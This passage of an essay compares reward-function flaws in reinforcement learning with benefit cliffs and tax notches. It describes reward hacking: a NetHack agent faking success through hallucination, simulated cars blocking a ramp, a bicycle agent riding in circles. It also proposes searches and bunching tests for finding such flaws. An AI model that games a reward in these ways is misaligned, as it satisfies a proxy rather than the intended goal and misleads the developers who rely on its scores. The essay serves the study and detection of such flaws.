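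An exploit can also remain in an environment for years because no training method is good enough to find it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) offers training tasks based on NetHack, a dungeon game. One task gives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down, and earlier methods often failed at it. *Motif* (2023) added a second reward based on a language model's judgments about what looks like progress in the game.

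*AI Finds A Way* recounts that the new agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, but without going down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold, and ate it. This caused hallucinations, which made monsters look like other, randomly chosen monsters. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this flaw, and the researchers suspected that the added reward had made exploration more powerful.

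*Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition" because the unwanted behavior appeared when the two rewards were combined, which is an interaction effect in the trained behavior. But rescoring the same attempt without the added reward would still give 1,000 for the false Oracle, so the flaw was in the task reward alone. The added reward apparently helped the agent find the exploit, and removing that reward might have hidden the flaw until a better agent found it. Developers therefore need to rescore attempts to see which terms reward an exploit, and also retrain agents to see which terms lead them to it.

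A clean result is only as good as the search behind it. If a search finds an existing exploit with probability q in each independent run, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For iBOB, q was 0.34, so a single run would miss the scheme 66% of the time, five runs would all miss it 13% of the time, and ten would all miss it 1.6% of the time. When q is unknown, 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only exploits that the same search would find in more than about 1% of runs. A stronger search can find the same exploit much more often, so earlier clean results are weak evidence of what a more capable agent will find.

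Developers can estimate q by planting a known exploit and counting how often the search finds it, much as Hemberg and colleagues did with iBOB. The estimate holds only for exploits about as hard to find as the planted one.

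## Where the comparison with microsimulation fails

A benefits analyst who raises one household's earnings from zero to $100,000 in small steps will find every sizable cliff in that range. Developers can't be sure of finding every perverse incentive in a reward, even with calculations, covering arrays and repeated searches. Rewards differ from benefit rules in several ways, some of which help the developer.

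### Rules to read and rules to query

An analyst can read benefit law, list its thresholds and test earnings on either side of each one. A developer can test a hand-written reward function the same way, but a learned reward model has no written thresholds to list. The developer can get its score for any response, but can't tell from its weights where the score will jump.

Random queries can easily miss a rare fault, as repeated searches can. Ordinary responses are also the wrong place to look. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that learned rewards often fail on behavior unlike the behavior in their training data.

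Written law can be ambiguous, though. In England and Wales, Carer's Allowance pays £83.30 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. A carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit of £196 loses the whole payment. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that officials and tribunals had interpreted the rules on averaging uneven earnings differently, and that guidance from 2020 was inconsistent with the regulations. A programmer coding this benefit would have to pick one interpretation, and the calculator could then give the wrong result for a particular carer.

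Such disputes don't arise with a reward model, because the score the developer sees is the score that training will use, before any rescaling. So the method still works, though the developer has to replace reading with sampling and targeted search.

### One number or a whole plan

A microsimulation can test earnings up to $100,000 in steps of $200 with 501 calculations. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a language model has far more. No developer can score them all, so a reward calculator can't show that a reward is free of perverse incentives. It can only compare behaviors that somebody has listed or a search has found.

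Households also have more options than a sweep of earnings covers. They can move savings, change what they report, or shift income between years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated economy, built by Zheng and colleagues, in which trained agents earned income under a tax schedule. The high-skill agents learned to avoid tax by timing their income. A calculator that varied income within a single period would have missed this. Benefits analysts can accept such gaps because most of their questions are about earnings, but the failures that worry developers often come from plans nobody thought of.

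### A population that training changes

Analysts use survey weights to estimate how many households of each kind a policy will apply to, and most policies change those numbers only modestly. When Ollonqvist and colleagues estimated how Finland's reforms would affect employment, they assumed a participation elasticity of 0.2, meaning that a 10% increase in the financial gain from working raises employment by 2%. Training can change an agent's behavior much more, raising the frequency of an action from 1% of attempts to almost all of them.

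Laidlaw and colleagues build this shift into a definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true objective over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. In the highway simulation where cars learned to block the ramp, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes as long as everyone drives normally, but the correlation breaks down once training optimizes speed.

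A high correlation between a proxy and the true reward doesn't guarantee that maximizing the proxy will produce good behavior. Suppose that in 99% of the states an agent visits, the proxy and the true reward are equal, at +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other 1%, the proxy is +3 and the true reward is −3. The correlation across all states is about 0.83, but an agent that learns to stay in the rare states gets the highest possible proxy reward and the lowest possible true reward.

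Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the agent for moving away from the base policy. They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves under such a penalty, and the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. In their experiments, penalizing changes in which states the agent reaches worked better than penalizing only changes in its choice of actions, as developers of language models usually do.

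In a reward calculator, weights based on the untrained agent go out of date as training proceeds, so the developer has to keep recording new states and repeating the calculation on them. This is more work than using a survey once, but the developer can collect new states at any time, while an analyst may wait years for the next survey.

### How far people respond to kinks and cliffs

An incentive affects behavior only if someone responds to it. Economists study these responses at two kinds of threshold: kinks, where the marginal rate changes, and notches, where the amount of tax or benefit itself jumps, as at a benefit cliff. If people adjust their earnings to a threshold, incomes cluster beside it, a pattern called bunching.

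Most people don't seem to adjust their incomes in response to kinks in the tax schedule. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) examined US tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the earned income tax credit, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this bunching. Incomes also bunched at the threshold where income tax starts, but at no other kink.

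Notches give people a much stronger reason to adjust. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing a bracket limit raised the rate on a person's whole income. Someone just above the limit took home less than someone exactly at it. The width of this range is

(ΔT + Δt · z*) / (1 − t − Δt)

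where z* is the threshold, ΔT a fixed loss at the threshold, t the marginal rate below it and Δt the increase in the rate. For the made-up household that lost a $3,000 child care benefit while facing a 69% rate, the width is 3,000 / 0.31, or about $9,700. Nobody who knows the rules and can adjust freely should earn an amount inside the range, because earning less would bring both more money and more free time.

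Many people had incomes in these ranges anyway. Waseem reports in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a thesis that includes the study, that about 90% of the wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in these ranges did not respond to the notch. If everyone could have adjusted, bunching would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. The share of people in these ranges declined slowly over the years.

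Newer studies find large responses to some cliffs. Li (2025) looked at US states that had expanded Medicaid, where childless adults lose eligibility above 138% of the poverty line. To qualify, those in two-person households lowered their earnings by about $700 in their lowest-earning month. The response was largest in 2015 and 2016, when the penalty for being uninsured was highest, and weaker after the penalty fell to zero in 2019. The income limit and the penalty had separate purposes, but together they probably gave people a stronger reason to keep their earnings down than the limit alone would have.

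According to WashU's *Public benefits ‘cliffs’ can trap low-wage workers, study finds* (2026), nearly 22% of low-wage US workers in at least one benefit program said they had acted to stay eligible, most often by declining extra hours. The survey relies on self-reports, so it doesn't measure how much work the cliffs prevent overall.

People respond weakly partly because they don't know their own rates. Dur, Harms and Non (2026), in *Tax Misperceptions and Labor Supply*, asked 1,878 Dutch adults how much they would keep of an extra €100 a month. The answers were off by 21.4 percentage points on average, and people with low incomes overestimated their rate by 28 points. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group a few sentences about actual rates. Two months later, people in that group who had overestimated their rate were working about 1.5 hours a week more than similar people who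 had not seen the information.

In the same experiment, the information added slightly over 2 hours a week among overestimators who were free to work more, but only 0.45 hours among those held back by health, caregiving or study, an increase that could easily be chance. In *Labor Supply Responses to Learning the Tax and Benefit Schedule*, Kostøl and Myhre (2021) estimated that such obstacles together reduce the response to incentives in Norway by about 70%. A letter explaining the rules raised the earnings elasticity from 0.06 to 0.15, half of the 0.3 they estimate for people who face no obstacles.

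People can also respond to incentives that don't exist. US Social Security pays less to some pensioners who earn above an exempt amount, but a little-known adjustment raises their later benefits once they go over it. Many would therefore gain by earning slightly more than the exempt amount. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, found that nearly all the bunching was below it, as if people thought that crossing it would cause a sudden loss of benefits. Carers in Sayce's review made the opposite mistake and missed a sudden loss that was real. Between 2019 and 2024, one in five claimants who combined caring with paid work had a detected overpayment because of their earnings, often with no way to know that they had crossed the limit.

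### Why an agent responds differently

Wage earners may not respond to a benefit cliff because they don't understand the rules or can't choose their hours. Neither limit applies to a reinforcement learning agent. If attempts that stop just short of a threshold score higher, training makes them more common, whether or not the agent understands the rules. An incentive that changes the behavior of one wage earner in ten could therefore shape almost everything an agent does, so analysts' experience that cliffs affect a minority of families is no reason for developers to expect a small effect on agents.

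In another respect, the agent is worse informed than any household. A person can hear about a cliff and avoid it without ever crossing it, but training can reinforce only behavior that the agent happens to try. If all its attempts fall on one side of a threshold, a reward on the other side has no effect, however large. Human elasticities can therefore overstate or understate the agent's response. A developer needs to know how often the starting policy tries the behavior and how that behavior's score compares with the scores of the attempts it would replace.

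### Clustering as a test for agents

Economists use bunching to detect a response without asking anyone, and developers could do the same with agents. Waseem's thesis includes a good model for such a test. Pakistan charged companies the larger of a tax on profit and a tax on turnover (total sales). With a profit tax of 35% and a turnover tax of 0.5%, the two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, and that point moves when either rate changes.

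For each group of firms, the study fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of reported profits, leaving out the area around the threshold, and measured the excess above the curve. An excess of 4.44 means that the number of extra firms is 4.44 times the number the curve predicts in one narrow band of profit rates.

| Firms | Threshold, as profit divided by turnover | Excess at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
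| 35% profit tax, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 1.43% | 4.44 |
| 20% profit tax, same years | 2.5% | 2.00 |
| 35% profit tax, 2008, no turnover tax | None (measured at 1.43%) | 0.02 |
| 35% profit tax, 2010, turnover tax doubled | 2.86% | 2.05 |

The cluster moved with the threshold and disappeared when the threshold was removed, so the rules must have caused it. The study concludes that firms were mostly misreporting their costs, because the turnover tax is too small to change real production much.

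Suppose an agent loses 0.5 in reward whenever its response exceeds 2,000 tokens. Out of every 1,000 responses, an agent trained without this penalty produces about 10 in each 100-token band near that length, while an agent trained with it produces 70 in the band just below 2,000. The extra 60 responses would fill six bands, so the penalty has probably shortened responses by up to about 600 tokens. The developer can then move the limit to 3,000, retrain, and see whether the cluster moves too. A 2,050-token response loses 0.5 in reward for only 50 extra tokens, so if many responses of that length remain, the agent either hasn't learned the limit or can't control its length well enough.

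This version of the test requires less guesswork than the original because a developer can train the comparison agent, while an economist has to guess what incomes would look like without the threshold. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) show that estimates of how responsive people are can depend heavily on assumptions about unobserved differences between them. Girgis and colleagues already provide evidence of this kind for agents, whose violation rates rose toward their 1% limits.

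A cluster doesn't show that anything is wrong, since developers may have set the threshold to bring behavior there. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) argues that when AI agents choose jobs or hours on people's behalf, a cluster shows that the agents responded to a tax rule, but not whether the people they act for are better off. A large cluster also doesn't always mean that behavior is highly responsive in general. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) found clear bunching among self-employed Norwegians but small elasticities.

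The lack of a cluster is even weaker evidence, because the agent may never have tried the side of the threshold with the higher reward. Many perverse incentives, such as the bonus that led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles, also involve no threshold. Clustering can't replace a search, but it is a useful check on thresholds that developers know about, and it needs only the agent's recorded attempts.

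### When a cliff is useful

Benefits analysts usually want gradual withdrawal, and the WashU survey researchers recommend it too. One study suggests the opposite may be true for rewards. In the length-penalty experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed. Six other methods either used sharp thresholds or applied length terms only to right answers, and one of those six collapsed.

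That tally only weakly supports thresholds, because it groups them with a different remedy and the more stable group includes a run with no length term. The collapsed group also seems to include GRPO-LEAD, even though its penalty for wrong answers doesn't depend on length.

Group normalization provides a better argument for thresholds. Once all 16 correct answers in a group are within a length limit, their rewards are equal and the pressure to shorten them stops. Under a continuous penalty, some answer is always the longest, so training keeps favoring shorter ones even after further cuts begin to hurt accuracy. A threshold still doesn't avoid the rescaling problem. If only one of the 16 answers exceeds the limit, it gets an advantage of about −3.9, however small the penalty.

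The direction of the jump also matters. A family at a benefit cliff is penalized for earning more, even though the government wants it to earn more. A reward can instead jump upward at the point where behavior becomes acceptable. Kleven and Waseem consider notches inefficient because they cause large responses even in people who are otherwise insensitive to incentives, but a developer would want such a response when training an agent to stop at red lights. The main objection to a benefit cliff is that a family loses money it needs, and nothing comparable happens when an attempt scores zero.

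Cliffs in rewards still cause problems. An agent far below the threshold gets no signal that it is improving, as with the 60% cutoff for software tests. Small measurement errors also have large effects. If a grader misjudges coverage by one percentage point at that cutoff, the reward changes by about 1, compared with 0.01 under a proportional reward. A carer who is a penny over the limit has the same problem. So a reward calculator should report cliffs, as a benefits calculator does, but leave the developer to decide whether each one is a fault.

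### Incentives and what the agent learns

Even a complete list of incentives would not be enough to predict what an agent will do. Two of Lee and colleagues' runs used the same reward, so a calculator would have given the same answer for both, but only one collapsed.

Behavior in new situations is even harder to predict from the reward. Suppose a question-answering agent gets the highest reward by abstaining when evidence is thin, and that in training the evidence happens to be thin only on questions about recent events. One agent may learn to check the evidence, and another to abstain whenever a question mentions a recent date. Both get the same reward in training, but when asked about a well-documented recent event, the first answers and the second abstains. No calculation on the training reward can distinguish them, because they differ in what they learned. Finding the difference requires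 testing the trained agents on questions where the two habits lead to different behavior.

A household calculator has the same limit. It can show that a raise would leave a family poorer, but not whether a parent will turn the raise down. Ollonqvist and colleagues note that governments around the world use such models even though the calculations often leave out behavior. When analysts need a forecast, they add an estimate of people's responses from other research. Ollonqvist and colleagues used an elasticity of 0.2, then checked the results with 0.1 and 0.3. Developers can similarly combine calculated reward gaps with measurements from short training runs, although an estimate from one model or task may not carry over to another. Economists have that problem too. According to a recent reanalysis, other changes at the time explain most of the employment gains once attributed to the expanded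 earned income tax credit.

This reply only partly succeeds. A poverty trap is a fault even if nobody changes their behavior because of it, because families in it work more and get nothing for it. But an unwanted behavior that a reward function scores too highly does no harm if no agent ever adopts it. The case for calculating a reward's incentives therefore depends much more than the case for microsimulation on whether the incentives predict behavior, now or later. Future behavior matters because an incentive can go a long time without affecting what agents do, as the flaw in the NetHack task did.
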